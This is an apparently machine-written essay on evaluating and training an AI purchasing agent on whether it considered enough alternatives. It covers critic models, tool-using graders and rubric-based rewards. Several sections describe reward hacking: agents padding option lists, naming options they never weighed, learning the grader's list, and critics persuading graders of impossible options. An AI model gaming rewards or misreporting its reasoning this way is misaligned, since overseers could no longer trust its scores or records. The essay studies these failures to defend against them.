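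A flat reward also favours whichever alternative is easiest to prove. Suppose the critic has a 95% chance of convincing the grader about shop stock, which is 7 points better than air freight, and a 60% chance with the second supplier, which is 15 points better. Ignoring the penalty, the critic expects more from a flat reward by naming shop stock, and the grader will then report less than half of the true loss. If the reward equals the accepted gain, the critic's expected reward is 0.95 × 7 = 6.65 for shop stock and 0.60 × 15 = 9 for the second supplier, so the critic names the second supplier.

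### When the critic finds nothing

When a critic names no missing options, this is evidence in the agent's favour only to the extent that the critic would have found a real omission. A critic that has the same gaps as the agent will miss the same options. A heavy penalty for wrong suggestions also weakens the evidence, because the critic then leaves out correct suggestions in which it has low confidence.

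How much the model reasons also matters. The single-call check of clinical notes by Fox and colleagues used extended reasoning and a recalibrated threshold. It caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. Without extended reasoning, the same prompt flagged 23.0% of the notes with omissions and 21.9% of the sound ones, so the absence of a flag was almost no evidence that a note was complete. If half of all notes had an omission, an unflagged note would have a 49.6% chance of containing one without the extra reasoning and a 40% chance with it.

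A developer should therefore have the critic return a log of its search with its answer. A critic that checked every stock location and supplier and found nothing gives some reason to trust the agent's set of options, while one that only reread the agent's summary gives hardly any. To turn the log into a probability, the developer still needs the critic's conditional detection rate.

### Critiques that point out missing content

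Early evidence for critics comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). They trained models at OpenAI to critique short summaries, each meant to cover one topic from a longer passage. People found about 50% more flaws in the summaries when they saw up to eight of the model's critiques than when they worked without them, and the largest increase was in complaints that a summary had left something out.

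People who see eight complaints may accept bad ones. To check this, the researchers had some writers plant a flaw in their own summaries and later judge other people's critiques of them. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the critiques made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without, so the additional critiques were about as sound as the rest. However, not all the planted flaws were omissions. Readers could also settle any complaint about missing content by looking at the passage, but no such text lists everything a purchasing agent could have done.

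Saunders and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. In one, the model judged directly whether each summary had flaws. In the other, it wrote a critique of each, and people judged how serious the critiques were. The direct judgments led to better choices, and the gap did not shrink with larger models. The models may have detected flaws that their critiques left out, although the researchers suggest that they could also have responded to a writer's style. If a model judges a set of options to be thin but can't name what is missing, a grader applying the alternatives criterion has nothing to check. A developer could still use that judgment to decide which decisions deserve a longer search by the critic.

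More recent reviewers suggest additions much more often, but many of their suggestions are wrong. One task in Chen and colleagues' experiments with altered answer keys was to list the words that fit a definition. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model found 10% of the words deleted from the keys, and the 72-billion-parameter version found 37.5%. But the larger model also added an average of 5.46 unsupported words to each complete key, compared with 1.10 for the smaller one. GPT-5.1 found 57% of the deleted words and proposed additions to 84% of the complete keys. Some of these additions may have been real synonyms that the reference dictionary lacked.

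This flooding matters less if each suggestion is easy to check. In another of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a stated rule, such as having a double letter, determined which words belonged. GPT-5.1 found 64% of the deleted words and proposed additions to 54% of the complete keys, but a simple program could have removed every wrong addition and kept the right ones. Purchasing options are much harder to check, so the penalty for a rejected option has to help limit wrong suggestions.

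The critic's instructions must also ask it to add missing options. A critic that only attacks what the agent wrote might show that air freight costs more than the agent thought, but it can't reveal the second supplier. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that review that only removes wrong entries never adds the missing ones, however many rounds it runs. They also examined 43,227 scored items from a working system whose answer keys had gone through adversarial review. Among the errors in the keys, omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions by about ten to one. These errors were judged by models. There was also no comparison without the review, so it's unclear how much the review contributed to that ratio.

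### Deliberation in ophthalmology

Deliberation between models can reduce omissions, but it may reduce other errors more. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested three councils of four models on 100 written eye cases. Each model proposed a diagnosis, four alternative diagnoses and five management steps. All four then commented on and ranked the anonymous answers, and one of them, the chair, wrote a final answer in the same format. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.6, compared the answers with experts' notes and recorded whether each could harm the patient through something it recommended, something it left out, or both.

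The councils gave far fewer harmful answers than the individual models, but omissions alone accounted for a larger share of those answers (60.4%, compared with 44.5% for the individual models). The larger share does not by itself show that deliberation causes omissions. Multiplying the published figures gives the share of all answers with each kind of error.

| Share of all answers | Individual models | Councils | Reduction |
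|---|---|---|---|
| With a harmful omission | 23.9% | 13.0% | 46% |
| With a harmful recommendation | 17.2% | 6.3% | 63% |
| With either | 30.9% | 16.0% | 48% |

The councils therefore made fewer errors of both kinds, but omissions fell by less. The split between the two kinds is approximate, since a second judge model agreed only moderately with the first about the type of harm (kappa 0.569).

Misaghi and colleagues suspect that the councils dropped useful findings that only some members had mentioned. This is likely because the chair had to include points of agreement, favour the higher-ranked answers, and keep only five of up to twenty management steps. GPT-5.2 Pro alone gave a complete management plan in 90% of cases, but its council did so in only 80%. A chair summarising a discussion of the late shipment under similar rules could easily drop the second supplier if only one member had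 suggested it.

The study did not test this kind of critic, because no model was rewarded for naming a missing step and no judge assessed each suggestion separately. Its results are a reason to keep every named option until the grader has assessed it.

### A convincing case for an impossible option

A critic that earns rewards by persuading the grader may learn to be persuasive rather than right. Suppose it proposes redesigning the product, an option worth 90 points. It writes that only one bracket needs to change and that the engineers once made a similar change in two weeks. Both statements could be true even though the tests for a new design take three months. A grader with little information about the factory may accept the option and report a loss of 35 points.

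Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of good work can look the same as a sound critique of bad work. Training a critic with rewards for winning an argument amounts to searching for the grader's mistakes. The critics in their experiment learned by imitating people's critiques instead, so the steady share of valid critiques is weak evidence of how a critic trained with such rewards would behave.

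Claims about omissions also seem to fail more often than other complaints. Fox and colleagues report figures from a companion audit of notes written by three commercial products. A panel checked each suspected error and upheld 32.2% of the reports of a wrong dose but only 6.1% of the reported omissions. When most claims are wrong, even a fairly good grader will accept many bad ones. Suppose a critic names 100 options, of which 10 are sound, and the grader accepts 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. It then accepts 9 sound options and 18 unsound ones, so two thirds of the options it accepts are unsound. If it accepted only 5% of the unsound options, two thirds of those it accepted would be sound.

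The developer can reduce wrong acceptances by putting the burden of proof on the critic. The grader then rejects the redesign, however plausible it sounds, unless a document shows that the engineers could have finished it in time. The grader can also estimate the option's value from the documents without reading the critic's argument. The agent's reply helps when the agent knows of an obstacle, such as the three months of tests, but an agent that never considered a redesign may not know why it would fail.

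These rules will also exclude some good options. The agent might have offered customers a discount for accepting late delivery, but no document would show in advance how many would agree. The critic could instead propose asking the customers, and the grader could value that step by how likely they are to say yes.

Naming the missing item also makes it easier for a person to check the grader. Fox and colleagues had a physician on their team review ten notes on which a system that checked facts one by one disagreed with a judge that assessed the whole note. The physician didn't know which system had given which verdict, and agreed with the fact-by-fact system on all ten. In six of them, that system had named the exact fact that the researchers had removed. The physician got through 70 items of various kinds in 58 minutes, so a purchasing manager could probably check a sample of the critic's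 claims without spending much time.

### Objectors in environmental review

United States environmental law has a similar division of labour. Federal agencies must study alternatives before taking major actions that affect the environment, and objectors can argue in court that an agency overlooked one. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a Supreme Court case about the licensing of nuclear plants, some opponents said the regulators should have studied energy conservation, but they had offered few specifics. The Court said that the idea of alternatives must be "bounded by some notion of feasibility" and that an agency doesn't have to discuss every alternative anybody could imagine.

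In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), a case about Mexican trucks on American roads, the objectors argued that the agency had considered too few alternatives. They lost on this point because they hadn't named the missing ones when the agency asked for comments. The Court added that the agency is still responsible for its own study and that some flaws are too obvious to need pointing out. By the same reasoning, a grader could mark down an agent that considered only waiting for the shipment, even if the critic said nothing.

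Under the courts' rule, an objector who fails to name an alternative in time loses the dispute, even if a good one existed. A developer who wants to know how well an agent thinks of options can't treat the critic's failure to name one as settling the question, because the agent may still have missed a good option.

### Graders that gather evidence

Disputes about availability often depend on facts that are in neither the agent's record nor the critic's argument. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe graders that can look for such facts before they reach a verdict. The survey represents this as a loop. At step t the grader has a state s_t, which contains the material it was given and its findings so far. It takes an action a_t, receives a result o_t and updates its state:

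a_t ~ π(· | s_t),  o_t = Ω(a_t),  s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)

Here π is the grader's policy for choosing actions, Ω returns the result of an action, and u adds that result to the state. When the loop ends at step T, the grader gives the verdict g(s_T). For the late shipment, the grader might query the stock system, find that the shops hold enough parts, and then look up whether the agent may recall them. The policy can be a fixed list of checks or depend on what the grader has found.

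You et al. warn that a grader without such access may mark down a valid approach simply because the approach is unfamiliar. An agent that borrowed parts from a sister factory could lose points for this reason.

An earlier version of the survey by You and colleagues sorts graders' tools into those that collect evidence and those that verify correctness. Judging missed options requires a different distinction, between tools that find options and tools that only test options already named.

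| What the grader does | Finds options? | Tests options? |
|---|---|---|
| Searches past cases | Yes | Only weakly, since conditions may have changed |
| Queries stock and supplier records | Yes, if the records contain them | Yes |
| Reads the agent's list of tools | Sometimes | Yes |
| Reads permissions and contracts | Rarely | Yes |
| Runs an option in a simulator | No | Yes |

Past cases can supply ideas that neither the agent nor the critic would have had. If a buyer once solved a similar delay by borrowing parts from a sister factory, a search for late shipments will find that case. The grader then has to check whether the factory had parts to spare this time. A search of past cases can't find an option that the company has always overlooked. EvalAgents, a system in the survey, similarly plans web searches to find grading criteria missing from the task description.

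Querying records works best when the grader can state a rule for what it wants. Chen and colleagues had three models list every word in a short list that fitted a rule, then had the same models write a small program that applied the rule. The models' own lists had F1 scores between 0.26 and 0.48, while the programs scored at least 0.98. Newer models that reason before answering made lists nearly as good as the programs' lists. With thousands of stock locations, a program is still the safer choice. The critic can write a query that returns every location holding the part, including the shops if the database covers them.

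A list of tools mainly shows what the agent could do, but a critic can sometimes use it to find a missed option. If the agent had a tool for messaging other suppliers and never used it, contacting them is an obvious option for the critic to consider. Permissions and contracts mostly rule options out. They can show that the agent was allowed to split the order, but a critic would seldom get the idea from them.

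A simulator estimates what a named option would have been worth. The grader can run air freight and the second supplier through the same 100 simulated months of demand and delays and compare the results. If the difference between them varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 100 independent runs has a standard error of 30/√100 = 3 points, which is small enough to detect a real difference of 15. Averaging over many possible futures also keeps the grader from judging the agent only by what happened. But a simulator built without a second supplier can't value one, and if its designers were too optimistic about delivery times, more runs won't correct the error.

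The grader should run these checks on a copy of the company's systems from the time of the decision, partly because testing an option in the live system might place a real order.

The evidence that such graders do better is mixed. You et al. compared five of them on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. These benchmarks mostly test whether a grader picks the answer people prefer, so they are a weak test of how well it searches for evidence. Nobody seems to have measured whether these tools help a grader find options that an agent missed. Some of the systems also decide when they have enough evidence. This is risky when the grader is looking for missed options, because a grader that has checked ten air carriers and keeps seeing similar prices may stop before it opens the supplier list.

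## Using the score as a training reward

A grader that overlooks the second supplier in an evaluation scores one decision too high. If a developer trains the agent on its scores, the agent adapts to whatever the grader rewards, including the grader's mistakes. The agent may learn to pad its record with weak options, name the options the grader usually names, neglect good options the grader can't recognise, and list options it never considered.

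### From score to training

A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the grader gives attempt i a reward Rᵢ. Training then makes the attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage of attempt i = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Only differences between attempts at the same task matter, so a grader that gives every attempt the same score provides no training signal.

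*Rubrics as Rewards* used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 16 attempts per question and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. It tested the results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The model scored 23.9% when trained on a single overall mark from 1 to 10, and 32.0% when trained on model-written rubrics. Giving the rubric writer a reference answer raised the score to 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% for human-written rubrics. Rubric rewards can therefore improve a model, and they work better when the rubric contains outside knowledge. These results are for answers to medical questions, though, and the paper left agents' tasks to later work.

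### What each scoring rule teaches the agent

The table applies the three scoring rules to behaviors the purchasing agent might learn, in the case where the grader knows all five available options and their values.

| What the agent does | Number listed | Share of known list | Omission loss | Value of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs waiting, air freight and cancelling, and books air freight | 3 | 60% | 15 | 55 |
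| Adds five more air carriers | 8 | 60% | 15 | 55 |
| Adds a line each on shop stock and the second supplier without weighing them | 5 | 100% | 0 | 55 |
| Also weighs shop stock, and chooses it | 4 | 80% | 8 | 62 |
| Also weighs the second supplier, and chooses it | 4 | 80% | 0 | 70 |

Counting the alternatives an agent lists rewards padding most directly, since each new carrier it names adds a point. Scoring the share of a known list that the agent covers gives no credit for extra carriers, but it still rewards weak options that are on the list. An agent that has already found the second supplier can raise its score from 20% to 80% by mentioning waiting, air freight and cancelling.

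Omission loss doesn't reward padding as long as the grader's values are right. But if the grader's estimates have random errors, a longer record gives it more chances to overestimate one of the agent's options, which can lower the loss. In the earlier example, the agent considered three options and the grader added ten, all equally good, so the loss of about 8 points came entirely from the grader's errors. Padding the record to ten equally good options would cut it to about 3.

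The agent can learn which options the grader tends to name under either rule that relies on a list. In the earlier example of 100 valuable options, the agent missed 20, of which the grader could name four. Only those four omissions lower the agent's score, so training teaches it to list them. The agent then misses only 16 options, but the grader can name none of them. The conditional detection rate has fallen from 20% to zero, and the score now shows no omissions. A developer who corrects scores with a detection rate measured before training will therefore get the wrong answer.

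The agent may get no credit for considering a good option that the grader missed. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the late shipment. The best option it considers is air freight in the first two, shop stock in the third and the second supplier in the fourth. A grader whose best option is shop stock reports losses of 7, 7, 0 and 0, so training favours the last two attempts equally. If the grader also wrongly treats splitting orders as forbidden, it ignores the second supplier and reports a loss of 7 for the fourth attempt too. Training then makes the fourth attempt less likely, even though it is the best. Counting options at least gives the second supplier the same point as any other option, but a coverage rule gives no credit for an option outside the list.

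Listing options without weighing them raises an agent's reward under all three rules, as the third row of the table shows. Omission loss is the easiest to exploit this way, because one sentence about the second supplier removes the entire 15-point loss even though the agent still books air freight.

### How models have exploited rubrics

Nobody seems to have published a study of these effects in agents trained on the alternatives criterion. The closest evidence comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which reports training models to answer medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three frontier models that took no part in the training checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria the grader had newly started to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three models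 rejected.

With the weaker grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger grader, it did not rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. The medical model trained with the weaker grader peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The grader accepted part of a multi-part requirement, treated something unstated as stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. A purchasing agent could exploit each mistake. For example, it could name the second supplier without comparing prices, or write that it had "looked at other sourcing" and get credit for both the second supplier and shop stock.

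A more accurate grader did not solve the problem. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. In the rubric, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% for avoiding something. The researchers present this imbalance as a plausible cause, since they didn't test other weightings. The alternatives criterion probably has the same weakness, because a simple version of it also rewards an agent for including things.

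Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, examined which grading errors do the most damage. They analysed training that rewards a model but penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In theory, such training changes the probability of each response y as follows:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(y) / β)

Here r is the reward, and a smaller β allows larger changes. Because the reward is in an exponent, errors about the best responses matter most. Suppose an agent chooses air freight 70% of the time, shop stock 20% and the second supplier 10%, and β is 5 points. With correct values, training raises the second supplier's share to 57% and the average value of the agent's choice from 57.9 to 65.2. If the grader scores the second supplier only as highly as air freight, its share falls to 6% and the average rises only to 59.5.

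Zhang and colleagues had a model compare pairs of strong answers and add rubric criteria that distinguished them. On health questions, rubrics refined with four varied pairs raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4%. The trained models still got worse eventually, but much later. The refined rubrics agreed with the final judge on 47.9% of pairs of strong answers, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors. The same model wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, so the result may be inflated, although scores on HealthBench rose too.

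### Whether a listed option was really weighed

A grader reads what the agent wrote, which may differ from what determined its choice. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to exam questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of these settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

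These models are old by now, and the experiments concern influences that a model leaves out of its reasoning. The alternatives criterion carries the opposite risk, that an agent writes about options that had no influence. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a result closer to this in *Rubric Dropout*. When they trained models on fixed rubrics to answer medical and science questions, the answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. A purchasing agent could similarly learn to end every record with a list of rejected options and a stock phrase about each.

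A developer can test whether an option mattered by changing the facts about it. Suppose the agent writes that it rejected the second supplier because of its price. The developer lowers the quoted price until that supplier is clearly the best option, leaves everything else the same, and runs the agent several times. If the agent keeps booking air freight and giving the same reason, it probably never weighed the second supplier. If it switches, the option does affect its decisions, although this can't prove what happened in the original run.

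The log of the agent's actions also helps. Asking the supplier for a delivery date is better evidence that the agent weighed the option than only mentioning it. But if the developer rewards such inquiries, the agent may learn to send them and ignore the replies.

### Making the reward harder to exploit

#### Pay for a better choice

A developer can remove the incentive to pad by paying for an option only if it raises the value of the best option considered. This doesn't stop the agent from adding a line about the second supplier and booking air freight. To prevent that, the reward has to depend on what the agent chose. The total loss has two parts:

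best available − chosen = (best available − best considered) + (best considered − chosen)

The first part is the omission loss, and the second is the loss from choosing badly within the considered set. An agent that mentions the second supplier without weighing it has a total loss of 0 + 15. Mentioning the supplier only moves the loss from the first part to the second, so an agent penalized for both parts gains nothing by doing it.

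In group-based training, the grader doesn't need to know the best available option. That option's value is the same for every attempt at one decision, so it cancels out when the method subtracts the group's average. The developer can use the value of the chosen option as the reward. If the agent chooses the best option it considered in each of the four attempts above, the rewards are 55, 55, 62 and 70, and the second supplier stands out even if the grader would never have thought of it. The grader's skill at valuing options therefore matters more in training than its skill at thinking of them.

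This reward works only if at least one attempt includes the second supplier, because training can't reinforce something the agent never tries. The agent will also learn to choose options that the grader overvalues. If the grader rates the redesign as possible, choosing it earns 90 points, so training needs the fixed check of availability too.

#### Charge for length

Another approach is to deduct a point for every option the agent lists. A sixth air carrier then loses the agent a point, while finding the second supplier still gains it 14. If the deduction is too large, the agent stops searching too early. An agent that has found shop stock and sees a 10% chance of finding something 8 points better expects to gain 0.8 points, so a one-point deduction would make it stop even if looking took almost no effort. The deduction should match the actual effort of finding and assessing an option. Deducting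 points per word is riskier, because the agent can lose fewer points by leaving out its reasons.

#### Hold back part of the list

Yang and colleagues tested a method that removes a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. It scores all attempts at a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. On science questions, an independent judge's score for their largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used the full rubric, and 16.4 points when it used about half the criteria. Each result comes from a single training run.

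Near-duplicates weaken the method. If a list contains both "use a second supplier" and "order some parts elsewhere", and the method removes each at random half the time, it removes both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and removing them together.

Random removal still rewards every entry on some steps, so an agent can eventually learn the whole list. To detect this, a developer can keep some entries out of training permanently. If the agent names 95% of the entries it trained on but only 50% of equally good entries that were held back, it has probably memorised the list. For omission loss, holding back whole decisions works better. If only the second supplier is missing from the list, the grader treats shop stock as the best option and gives the wrong loss.

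#### Refresh the list during training

A fixed list becomes less useful as the agent learns it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) therefore added criteria throughout training. For each question, a model compared eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the model being trained and one from an earlier version of it, and turned the differences into about eight new criteria. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, the trained model's win rate was 55.0%. The rate was 46.4% with human-written rubrics alone, and 48.1% when the new criteria were drawn from single answers instead of pairs. Some of the new criteria penalised answers for listing too much, which would also discourage padding.

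The instructions required every new criterion to come from one of the two answers. This prevents the model from inventing requirements, but it also keeps any option that neither answer mentions off the list. If an agent names the second supplier only once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts will rarely include one that names it. Training also tends to make a model's answers more alike, so a developer should collect new options early.

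#### Add what agents discover

When an attempt includes a good option that isn't on the list, the developer can add it after review. The review matters more in training than in a one-off test. If the developer adds the redesign without reviewing it, the agent is rewarded for proposing it every time a shipment is late, and soon proposes it in most attempts.

*RubricArmor* (Tkachenko et al., 2026) describes a way to fix some faults before training starts. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion in the rubric. A second model, which sees only the task and the answer, names what is missing, and the system turns relevant omissions into new criteria. For the late shipment, the first model would write a record that earns full marks under the current rubric, and the second would look for better options. The first model's answer shows the developer what a fully trained agent might produce,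 but the second model can only add options it thinks of.

### Reward or audit

A developer can also leave the alternatives criterion out of the reward and use it only to audit the agent. The agent then has no direct incentive to write for the grader, so a long list of options is better evidence of a real search. But an audit doesn't improve the agent by itself. Somebody has to read the results and change the training, the instructions or the information the agent receives.

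No study appears to have compared the two uses directly, but experiments with rubrics show why an independent check is valuable. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the training grader's score kept rising, reaching 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. A developer who saw only the training grader's score would have kept training. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so the researchers used it only every 20 steps. At that price, it is affordable for an audit but not for scoring every attempt.

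*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. The researchers show the model the rubric, collect its answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to give the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weaker grader, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training score kept rising. But the measure depends on the rubric, so it can't reveal that the rubric omits the second supplier.

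In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a grader known biases to study when a model starts to exploit them. A developer could do the same in a trial run by having the grader give a small bonus for mentioning delivery by drone. If drones start to appear in the records of late shipments, the agent is learning the grader's preferences, and the developer can see how quickly.

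It is probably best to train the agent on the value of its choices and audit the options it considers, using different decisions and a different grader for the audit. Even an audit score becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose between versions of the agent, because the highest of several scores tends to be an overestimate (the optimizer's curse). Developers should keep a final set of decisions for testing the chosen version and use it only once.
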